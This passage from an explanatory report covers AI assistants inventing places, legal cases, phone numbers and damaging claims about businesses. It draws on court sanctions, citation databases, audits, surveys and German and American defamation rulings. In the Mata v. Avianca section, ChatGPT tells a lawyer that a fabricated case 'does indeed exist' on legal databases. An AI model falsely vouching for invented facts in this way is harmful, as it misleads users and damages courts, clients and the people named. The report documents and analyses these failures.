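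The change in the Peruvian story matters more. Gongora Meza stopped the tourists before they came to harm, but a summary labelled as AI-generated in the OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025) states that such misinformation has left tourists stranded in remote areas. (The OECD says that material in the monitor does not represent its official views.) Anyone using the entry to count people harmed would count a danger the guide warned about as something that had happened.

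The same story appears in *Bad travel advice from AI* (Hughes, 2026), an article written for Bodog, a betting company. The *Arizona Daily Star* published it on October 2, 2026, with the byline "Stuart Hughes for Bodog". The next day, ChinaTechNews ran the list under the same title (ChinaTechNews, 2026), with its own staff byline and a link to Bodog. In this version, the $160 sounds like a fee for visiting the canyon rather than the cost of getting to a rural road.

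A search for the canyon's name therefore finds plenty of apparent confirmation, but all of it traces back to one guide's conversation with the BBC, so the five articles are evidence of only one hike. This doesn't make his account doubtful, since the guide, Gongora Meza, described a specific encounter, gave his name and knows the area.

### Why wasted trips are rarely reported

These incidents show that some people will phone, drive or hike because of a false recommendation, and that staff at real businesses then have to deal with them. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people received such recommendations or acted on them. PPC Land reports that AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. If one user in a million wasted a trip each month because of a false summary, 2,500 people would be affected, and a few news stories a year would be consistent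 with that rate or with one a hundred times lower.

Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism, told CNN that research suggests 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. These can include wrong information about the length of a walk or the expected weather, so the figure is little help in estimating how often itineraries include invented places.

Most people who waste a trip looking for an invented place have no reason to tell anyone. Someone who cannot find a clinic at 410 Main Street may assume that it has moved and try another. Even if they suspect that the assistant invented it, they have lost perhaps an hour and some petrol, which is too little to justify a formal complaint.

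Most of the incidents became public because a real person kept hearing from misdirected customers. Weldborough has one hotel, so everyone who wanted the springs asked Probert. Soundslice took weeks to find the cause, even with error logs. In a city, people looking for an invented family doctor would ask different receptionists and passers-by, so no one would see a pattern. Stefanina's and Anna Mae's also have staff who can complain on Facebook, which an invented doctor does not. News reports will therefore tend to include false claims about real businesses and miss wholly invented businesses.

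The eight incidents also include no case of an assistant placing a real provider in the wrong city or recommending a closed business as open, although the audits found both errors to be common. Wrong cities outnumbered invented surgeons in the 2023 audit of eyelid surgeons, and closed venues outnumbered likely invented ones in Bali. People usually blame a closed venue on an old listing, so it is less likely to be reported than an invented sacred canyon.

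Losses to a business can be even harder to see. Customers who read that the Viridian Bookshop had closed stayed away, and Bush learned why only because one of them eventually came in. Invented cases in court filings are much better documented, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases a filing cites.

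## Invented legal cases in court filings

A legal citation gives the exact location of a court decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the rulings of American federal appeals courts. Anyone with access to that volume can check whether the cited case is there. The opposing side has a reason to check, because an argument based on a nonexistent case is easy to defeat. A judge who finds a false citation often describes it in a written decision. Courts have therefore produced the fullest public record of fabricated entities.

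### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent example was Mata v. Avianca, a federal case in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for earlier decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine.

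The judge, P. Kevin Castel, reconstructed the exchange in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy extends the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed prompts such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made up cases to fit. Like a request for three family doctors, these prompts were worded as if suitable answers existed, and they asked for several.

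One invented case was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 appeals court ruling. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who missed an overbooked flight. Its citation leads to a real case with a different name. Another invented case, Petersen v. Iran Air, cites itself as precedent.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and Castel could not find several of them either. He ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the original filing without reading any of the cases, submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. By then Schwartz had searched for Varghese but could not find it. He testified that he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get.

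Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. The reply contained no evidence from outside the model. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked.

In June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. Castel also noted that a false case can damage the reputation of anyone it names. ChatGPT created the same risk when it invented a lawsuit against the radio host Mark Walters.

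### A database of 2,203 decisions

A month before the Mata ruling, an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious cases, possibly with ChatGPT's help. The decision is in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on false AI-generated material, and discussed the use of AI more than briefly. Charlotin leaves out cases where only an opponent made the accusation, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

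Willison (2025), in a post also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, put the total at 116 on May 25, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 by December 29. Charlotin listed 1,455 decisions on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, 1,492 of them American. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gives the most recent figure, 2,203 on October 19, including 1,264 from 2026.

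The database grew by about 2.7 decisions a day from May to December 2025, 5.3 a day from then to mid-May 2026, and 5.0 a day from then to October 10. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or Charlotin may have reached the limit of what one person can add. He told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

Many decisions also enter the database late. If 1,264 of the 2,203 decisions date from 2026, the other 939 are older, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. It was therefore missing nearly a quarter of the pre-2026 decisions now known, and the current total for 2026 is probably too low as well.

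### Who files false citations, and what is wrong with them

In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. About 20 involved only others, such as experts, prosecutors and judges. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 so far.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 American cases involving lawyers. Solo practices and firms with up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms responsible. Such firms make up much of the profession, so this does not prove that their lawyers are more careless. ChatGPT was involved in about half of the cases where a tool was identified, but that may only reflect its popularity.

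Most entries involve a nonexistent case, often alongside other errors. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from January 13 to 26, 2026, 47 involved at least one fabricated case, 14 a misrepresented real case, and 11 a false quotation. Across the whole database, Demir counts 933 decisions, or 42%, in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that looking up the case's name will not reveal.

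### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of decisions can rise because more people use AI, the models make more errors, or more opponents and judges check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured the models' errors separately by giving the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT's default free model and checking more than 8,000 citations. A citation counted as false if it matched no real case or if its name and location belonged to different cases.

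About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, still only about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate. Wider use and more checking probably explain most of the growth in Charlotin's database, although newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives each document more chances to contain a false one.

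Researchers would need the total number of AI-assisted filings to calculate how often they contain invented cases, and no court keeps that total. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that the 719 cases then in the database were a very small share of American litigation. But many lawsuits may involve no AI, so the comparison does not show that the risk is low for those who use it.

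Some false citations go unnoticed, and a judge may ignore others or deal with them without a written decision. Counts of the known cases also differ. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American decisions, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Opposing lawyers can miss invented cases if they rely on AI too. In June, Amir (2026) reported in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

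### Penalties, and payments to those who check

Most of the recorded consequences are mild. In the January sample, 16 of the 50 decisions ended in a warning alone, and only four required anyone to pay. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers listed a sum of money. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case. These sums include penalties and the other side's legal costs.

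Courts often treat a lawyer's conduct after invented cases are found as seriously as the original error. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have received lighter penalties if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

Lawyers can now recover the cost of checking an opponent's citations. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reported. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a similar order in New York, where the judge had already ended the case because of the false citations. Some judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's false cases. At least two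 refused to award such lawyers their fees or other relief, according to an *ABA Journal* article excerpted by Currier (2026).

### Research tools made for lawyers

Schwartz used a general chatbot, but legal publishers sell assistants that search the publisher's collection of cases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these products with 202 preregistered questions. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI gave hallucinated answers to 17% to 33% of the questions. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two. All three did better than GPT-4 without a search tool.

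In these figures, which reach up to a third of answers, Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, even if every case it cited was real. For instance, they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real case in which a different judge had written the opinion.

The results are also old, since the researchers finished their first round of tests in April 2024 and added the Westlaw tool for a version of the paper dated June 2024. LexisNexis has since released a new generation of its product, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on current tools. Errors still reach the courts. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

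Demir's own test from October 2026 measures whether newer models decline to choose an answer when the correct one is missing. Each question gives an excerpt from a real court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) removed. The model must choose the missing holding from five options or answer that none of them fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with one from another case. Six general language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a rate of 67%.

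These rates show how readily a model accepts a plausible authority when it could decline. They do not measure how often models invent cases, because the models ran with little or no reasoning and every option was a real holding. Jev, a more cautious system that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose wrongly in only 30% of those questions. But it answered "none" for 26% of the questions that did include the correct holding, compared with less than 8% for each of the general models. HalluLens found the same trade-off with invented businesses.

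A second model can help a lawyer decide what to check. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another model agreed with it, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent for unnecessary human review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This trade-off is worthwhile for a lawyer because an extra lookup takes only a few minutes, while a false citation may lead to a penalty.

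Automatic checkers can also mistake real cases for invented ones when their database lacks them. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free but incomplete collection of American decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the real citations missing from CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The audits of doctors had the same problem with real clinicians missing from a register. This gap hurts people without lawyers most, because they rarely have access to the fuller commercial databases.

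### Invented cases inside legal databases

Castel attached the false Varghese opinion to his ruling as an example, marked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis imported its full text and automatically added links to its citations, some of which led to other invented cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image, according to UNC Law Library.

Both services now put warnings on decisions that discuss false citations and try to leave those citations unlinked, though they have sometimes mistakenly linked an invented case to the real one at the same location. The precautions seem to have worked for Varghese. By June 2026, only one other court had cited it, as an example of a hallucinated case.

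A ruling that relies on an invented case is more dangerous, because the reader has no warning that the case is fake. A lawyer who finds the case there has a genuine court document that appears to confirm it. Bloomberg Government reports that the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee has criticised two federal judges for publishing rulings affected by AI errors. Charlotin also lists an Indian decision from January 2026, involving four fabricated cases, in which it was the judge who had used AI.

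### Nobody has to check a clinic

American federal rules require anyone who signs a court filing to make a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026 and required filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Demir reports that Texas has proposed a similar rule.

A patient has no comparable duty to verify the name when an assistant recommends Dr. Whitlow. No opponent gains by exposing the mistake, and no judge records it. A competing clinic might benefit from a correction, but it never sees the conversation. The 2,203 court decisions show how many false citations can be found when other people have the means and a reason to check, but they do not establish that assistants invent cases more often than clinics or restaurants.

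## Surveys and simulations of the cost to customers and businesses

The harm from false recommendations depends on how many people ask assistants about businesses and products, and how many act on the answers without checking them. Surveys give rough estimates of both, but their results vary greatly with how the questions are worded.

### How many people ask an assistant where to go

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 49% said they ever used chatbots. Of all adults, 42% used them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. 60% said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. None of the published questions was about choosing a business, so the results don't show how many people use AI for that purpose.

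Three surveys from 2025 came closer. Consumer Reports (2025), an American consumer organisation, asked recent chatbot users what they had used the chatbots for. The research firm Accent surveyed smartphone owners for the Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, and published the results as *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025). The third is Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*.

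| Survey | Date and sample | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | March 2025, 1,045 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past three months | Getting recommendations, for example for television programmes, restaurants or purchases | 11% |
| Accent | March to April 2025, 2,851 UK smartphone owners | Using AI most often when searching the web for a product to buy | 3% |
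| Which? | September 2025, 4,189 UK adults | Using AI tools to search for products, services and advice | 51% |

The figures differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Recent chatbot users made up 47% of the full Consumer Reports sample, so about 5% of American adults had asked for recommendations in the previous three months, and some of them only wanted a television programme to watch. Accent's 3% counts only people who mainly used AI to find products. Among AI users who mainly used another method, 41% said they sometimes used AI to find products. Together these answers imply that about 18% of smartphone owners had used AI to look for something to buy. The 51% from Which? is the broadest figure, and the most common purposes among those users were advice on a subject and general information.

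Companies that sell marketing tools to local businesses report much higher use. A survey by BrightLocal, which sells local-search tools, found that 45% of American consumers had used AI for a local business recommendation in the past year, according to Hartzer's *AI Local Business Recommendations Went From 6% To 45% In A Year* (2026). Yext, which sells a service that manages businesses' online listings, ran a global survey for its *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026). In that survey, 42.7% of respondents had used AI for local search in the past month, and 28% said an AI recommendation had led them to try a new local business in the past six months.

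These surveys are newer than the independent ones, so some of the difference may be real growth. But a rise from 6% to 45% in a year is hard to reconcile with Pew's figures, in which chatbot use of any kind rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. No independent survey from 2026 appears to include a direct question about choosing a local business.

### How often people check

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses March 2025 browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. On visits to pages with a summary, people clicked a link in the summary 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

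The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, which may lead to fewer clicks anyway. Pew had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and it recorded at most three of each summary's links. The searches covered every subject, and people may check a restaurant more carefully than a fact about history.

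People say they check more often than this. In a six-country survey for Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had recently seen an AI answer in their search results said they always or often clicked its links. If that third clicked only half the time and nobody else clicked at all, people would still open a source on about 16% of visits. The two studies covered different people and countries, but a gap that large suggests people overstate how much they check.

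According to Yext's *Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026), more than 93% of users take a "verification step", such as searching Google, visiting the business's website, or looking at its reviews or social media profile, before they act on a recommendation. Those steps would probably expose the imaginary Dr. Whitlow, who has no website, but they would make Port Ellery Premier Physicians, which has a planted website and reviews, look more convincing.

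Asking a second assistant is not a reliable check either. Among people who search with AI, Which? found that 23% often or always compare the results with those of another AI tool, but Churilov found that models from different companies invent many of the same package names.

### What customers and businesses lose

Most customers who act on an invented recommendation probably lose time phoning or travelling to a place that doesn't exist and then looking for another. Some also lose money, as the tourists in Peru did. The risk to safety is greatest when the false information concerns a remote route or medical care. A delay in finding a doctor can matter even if the patient eventually finds a good one. A customer who reaches a fraudster can lose far more than the price of the original purchase.

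An invented business costs its real competitors less than it appears to, because it cannot serve anyone. A patient who fails to find the invented Dr. Whitlow will usually end up with a real doctor. The main loser is the real doctor whose place on the list Dr. Whitlow took, since the patient may go to another real practice instead. A fake business planted by a marketer can do more damage, because the marketer can answer the phone and sell the patient's enquiry.

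A real business can lose customers when AI gives false information about it. Stefanina's had to refuse customers who wanted deals it had never offered, and the Viridian Bookshop lost at least one visit when Google described it as closed. Wolf River alleges larger losses in its defamation case, which the next section covers. A business that assistants never mention also loses potential customers, but its owner has no false statement to complain about.

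No published study appears to have measured the total losses from fabricated entities. An estimate would require the number of recommendation requests, the share of answers with false names, the share of people who act on those names and the average cost when they do. The surveys give a loose range for how many people ask for recommendations, but not for how often they ask. The audits give false-name rates for particular models and prompts. Nobody has measured how often people act on a false name or what it costs them.

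### Wrong telephone numbers

A wrong telephone number can connect a customer to a scammer. After a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scammer's number for Chase Bank, the marketing agency Seer Interactive used 178 prompts to ask seven AI products for the telephone numbers of well-known companies. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports that 91% of the answers included a number.

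The 36% in the title is the share of phone numbers that did not appear on the customer service pages Seer had compiled for each company. A large company has many genuine numbers, and Seer might not have found the page that lists a particular one. Seer gives the example of IHG Hotels, where different sources list different numbers that may all reach the company. When Seer checked the numbers against companies' Google Business Profiles instead, only 27% matched, so 73% would be wrong by that standard.

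Scores for individual products range from 68% for ChatGPT, which Seer calls the least accurate, to 89% for Gemini. The overall rate of 64% is lower than all of these scores, so it cannot be their average and must measure something different.

The products mostly copied phone numbers instead of making them up. When an answer cited a source, the number appeared on the cited page 93% of the time. But 59% of the cited sources belonged to third parties, such as GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers. These sites can be out of date, and scammers may be able to add numbers to some of them.

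All three of Seer's checks compared numbers with web pages, so they do not show how many numbers would have reached a fraudster. The danger also depends on the type of business. Gazan and colleagues found that a wrong number for a doctor often reaches another medical office. Someone who calls a bank, however, expects to give account details. Seer sells services that change how companies appear in AI answers, so it benefits if companies worry about this problem, but it advises consumers to get telephone numbers from a company's official website.

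### Two in three British retailers

Retail Focus reports that the chatbots gave at least one false fact about 64% of the British high-street retailers in Searchable's test, which also found the false addresses described earlier. Searchable compared the chatbots' answers with each retailer's verified information, but didn't survey the retailers about lost sales.

The 64% depends heavily on how many questions Searchable asked about each business. About one answer in 16 was false. If errors were independent, 16 answers about a retailer would give a 64% chance of at least one false fact (1 − (15/16)¹⁶), and 50 answers would raise it to about 96%. The article does not give the number of retailers, so readers cannot tell how many answers covered each one. The error rate per answer is more informative. It ranged from 4% for ChatGPT and 5% for Gemini to 10% for Perplexity.

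Customers may blame a shop for a chatbot's mistake. Retail Focus cites a 2026 Rithium survey of British and American online shoppers who already used AI, in which 58% said they lose trust in a brand when AI gives wrong information about its products. This figure is self-reported and does not show how many stopped buying. The Retail Focus article also ends with a link to Searchable's own products.

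### If one restaurant visit in ten followed a model's advice

The most detailed estimate of money gained and lost comes from a simulation, and it leaves fabrication out. Chen and colleagues calculated how restaurants' revenue would change if people chose 10% of their restaurant visits according to a model's recommendations. For each restaurant,

change in annual revenue = α × (share of recommendations − share of current visits) × total visits in the neighbourhood × typical spending per transaction

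where α is the fraction of visits that follow the model, here 0.1. The researchers estimated current visits from the location data of mobile phones, adjusted to match the population of each area, and took the median spending at each restaurant from transaction records.

Suppose a neighbourhood of Port Ellery has a million restaurant visits a year. The Harbour Grill gets 2% of them, or 20,000, and customers typically spend $25 per visit. If 10% of visits follow the model's recommendations and the restaurant receives 3% of those recommendations, it gains 0.1 × (0.03 − 0.02) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 visits, worth $25,000. If the model never recommends it, it loses 2,000 visits, worth $50,000.

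In the simulation, money moved from chains to independent restaurants and from fast food to places with table service, on average across five models and five cities.

| Type of restaurant | Average change per location per year |
|---|---|
| Seafood restaurants | +$23,840 |
| Bars | +$20,576 |
| Independent restaurants | +$14,326 |
| Cafés | −$3,913 |
| Fast-food outlets | −$13,525 |
| Chick-fil-A | −$35,767 |
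| McDonald's | −$42,354 |

Independents gain on average, but many would lose money while the popular ones would gain a lot. Under the formula, any restaurant that a model never names loses exactly a tenth of its visits, whether it is a chain or a family business. Each model left out a large share of restaurants even when it chose from a list of real ones.

The 10% is an assumption rather than a forecast. Every gain and loss is proportional to α, so 5% would halve them and 20% would double them. The reported 95% confidence interval for independents, $13,042 to $15,611, reflects variation between restaurants and does not cover errors in the assumptions.

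The simulation redirects a tenth of all visits, regardless of the occasion. This is its least realistic assumption, because it makes a commuter stopping for a quick breakfast as likely to consult the model as a couple planning an anniversary dinner. Few people need an assistant to find a McDonald's. The models were also asked for "restaurants", which may have led them to pass over fast food. The loss for McDonald's is therefore probably too high. The simulation also assumes that total visits stay the same, that the 320 imaginary diners are equally common, and that restaurants have room for everyone sent to them.

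The formula leaves out invented restaurants, which have no visits or spending records. The results therefore measure the effect of recommending some real restaurants more than others. The $14,326 and $42,354 figures don't include the time diners lose looking for restaurants that don't exist.

### Who is likely to be worst served

In the audits, models named more unmatched restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visits and online reviews. Without search, they also did worse on financial advisers in smaller cities. Searchable's co-founder says errors affect small retailers more than large brands. That fits the evidence on the long tail, but the article gives no figures for it.

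Some customers may pay more because of what a model assumes about them. Chen and colleagues found that, when choosing from identical lists of restaurants, the models recommended more expensive places to tourists than to local residents with the same income. Typical spending at the recommended restaurants was more than twice as high for the richest profiles as for the poorest. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers then gave every profile the same budget. The restaurants recommended to the richest profiles still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest, and those recommended to people over 80 cost $12.10 more than those recommended to children. All of these restaurants were real, so checking them against a business register would not reveal the extra cost.

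Exposure is higher among younger people. Which? found that 75% of people aged 18 to 34 search with AI tools, compared with 24% of those aged 65 and over. Among the younger users, 30% often or always use these tools instead of consulting a healthcare professional. But older people can also be exposed when Google shows them an AI summary, or when a relative they depend on asks a chatbot to recommend a nursing home.

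No study has compared actual losses between groups of customers. Judging from the audits, the risk is probably highest for someone who needs a family doctor or nursing home, uses a cheap assistant that does not search, and has no other source of advice. People in small towns and people who ask in languages other than English may also face a high risk, but the audits barely covered them.

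## Defamation claims by businesses and people

Defamation law lets people and companies sue over false statements that harm their reputation. If an assistant wrongly tells patients that the licensing board suspended Dr. Priya Nair, for example, she can sue. Defamation lawsuits over AI-written text are still rare. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted two cases in June 2026 as the eighth and ninth in American courts. By then, Charlotin had listed more than a thousand American decisions about false AI citations.

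### What a claimant has to prove

The details differ between countries and between American states, but four elements matter most here.

The statement must be a false claim of fact about the claimant that damages their reputation. "The board suspended Dr. Nair in 2023" is a claim of fact because anyone can check it against the board's records. "Dr. Nair is a mediocre doctor" is mostly opinion, which the law protects more strongly.

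Defamation requires publication, which means that someone other than the person it describes received the statement. A chatbot's reply to a single patient is enough. If only Dr. Nair ever asks the question, the answer has not been published.

The third element is fault. In the United States, a private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must prove this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. This is hard to do when a model wrote the statement and no employee read it first.

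The claimant must also have suffered damage, such as lost contracts or distress. Under Delaware law, the claimant need not prove a specific financial loss for some especially harmful kinds of statement. Tennessee law does not presume damage, but it accepts distress or humiliation as proof.

### Why hosts have protection and AI companies may not

If a stranger posts the false claim about Dr. Nair on an American review site, she can sue the stranger but generally not the site. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Without this protection, a site with millions of reviews would have to check each one or risk being sued. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create.

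When a model writes that the board suspended Dr. Nair and the claim appears on no web page, there is no third-party author to sue. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The argument is strongest for invented claims. It is harder to apply when an AI Overview closely repeats a false statement from a web page, because someone else provided that information.

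American courts have only begun to consider the question. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes Bouck, in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform can become a "creator" of unlawful content through its generative AI tools. Katten notes that the court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true and that its ruling does not bind other courts.

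The European Union's Digital Services Act gives similar protection to services that transmit or store other people's information. A host can lose that protection if it learns of illegal content and does nothing, and a court can order even a protected host to stop an infringement. German law also distinguishes between those who make an unlawful statement and those who only help spread it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts have long placed search engines in the second group, so they are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation.

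### Two publishers and a scam they had no part in

On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. The claimants were the publishing house Verlagshaus24, which has 12 imprints, and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond.

On January 20, a search for the publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. A search on January 26 produced a similar answer. The overviews linked the publisher to companies that run subscription traps, in which customers sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. They also claimed that it billed people after phone calls that never took place, demanded money from customers who had already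 paid, and kept changing its name.

Both overviews conflated the publishers with the other companies. According to PPC Land, the first source both cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other companies, and a trade association confirmed in an affidavit that no connection existed.

The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers resubmitted it through an online form. The publishers said a search on February 10 still produced a similar overview. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a different name.

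Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers were connected to the other companies. It also presented real complaints from review sites and forums about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and name changes. A search engine that had only linked to those complaints would have had a strong defence.

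### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own words

The court based its decision partly on the form of the answer. The overview affirmed the query, arranged its claims under headings that none of the sources used, and ended with advice. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for the text.

The court gave the most weight to the claims that appeared in no source. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites over those claims, because the owners had never made them. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, the publishers would have no adequate remedy for a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove.

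Google relied on two decisions of Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, the court ruled that search engines need not check pages in advance, because people could not use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges said that ordinary links already make the internet usable, so an AI Overview is not essential. The 2013 decision concerned search suggestions, which the judges said differ from an overview because they suggest a question rather than supply an answer.

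They also held that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. This is technically feasible, since Xu and colleagues used a language model to make such comparisons. But Google would have to check each answer just before it appears, while Xu and colleagues did so afterwards, and automated checks also make mistakes.

Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court applied a rule from German press law that people who read only the front page of a newspaper may take a self-contained statement there at face value. The publisher remains liable even if further reading would correct it. Nothing in the overview's text suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to verify every overview, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. In Pew's browsing data, people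 clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits, which supports the court's view of how people read.

Some of the statements were opinions, including the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices. German law protects even poorly founded opinions, but this one rested mainly on the false connection to other companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at the company held it. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. The customer reviews did not show this because they were mostly about poor service, not about people being tricked into subscriptions.

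### The order and the appeal

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight kinds of claim about the first publisher and seven about the subsidiary. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of Google's managers for up to six months. The order is not limited to Germany. Google argued that an update had already removed the texts, but the court found that they could return and that Google had not made a binding promise to prevent this.

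The publishers lost on two points. The court considered the claim that they worked with a debt collector too mild to require proof from Google, and the publishers did not disprove it. They also objected to a statement about unethical sales methods that did not appear in either overview. Google had to pay 80% of the court fees, and each publisher paid 10%.

The judgment was a preliminary injunction, an urgent order to stop, so it awarded no damages. German courts can also order someone to stop making an unlawful statement without finding them at fault. The judgment therefore does not establish that Google was careless or that the publishers lost sales.

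*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that Google plans to appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to be public as of early December 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* entry lists the injunction as in force. An appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Preliminary injunction cases in Germany cannot be appealed further to the Federal Court of Justice, so the Federal Court will probably have to address AI-written statements in a different case. Vetrugno expects that case to be an appeal from a May 2026 ruling in Hamm, which applied unfair-competition law.

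Other German rulings support the same conclusion, though on different legal grounds. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, the basis of the Munich claim, to a chatbot's fabrication. Data protection law did not help the publishers because it covers only human beings, but someone in Dr. Nair's position might also be able to use it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The earliest major American ruling, however, favored the AI company. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT wrongly described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, the court granted summary judgment for OpenAI, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial.

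The circumstances strongly favoured OpenAI. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document he asked about, and OpenAI had disclosed in its terms that outputs could be inaccurate. Riehl also had a copy of the actual complaint. He testified that he had doubted the answer from the start, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Riehl had not believed it.

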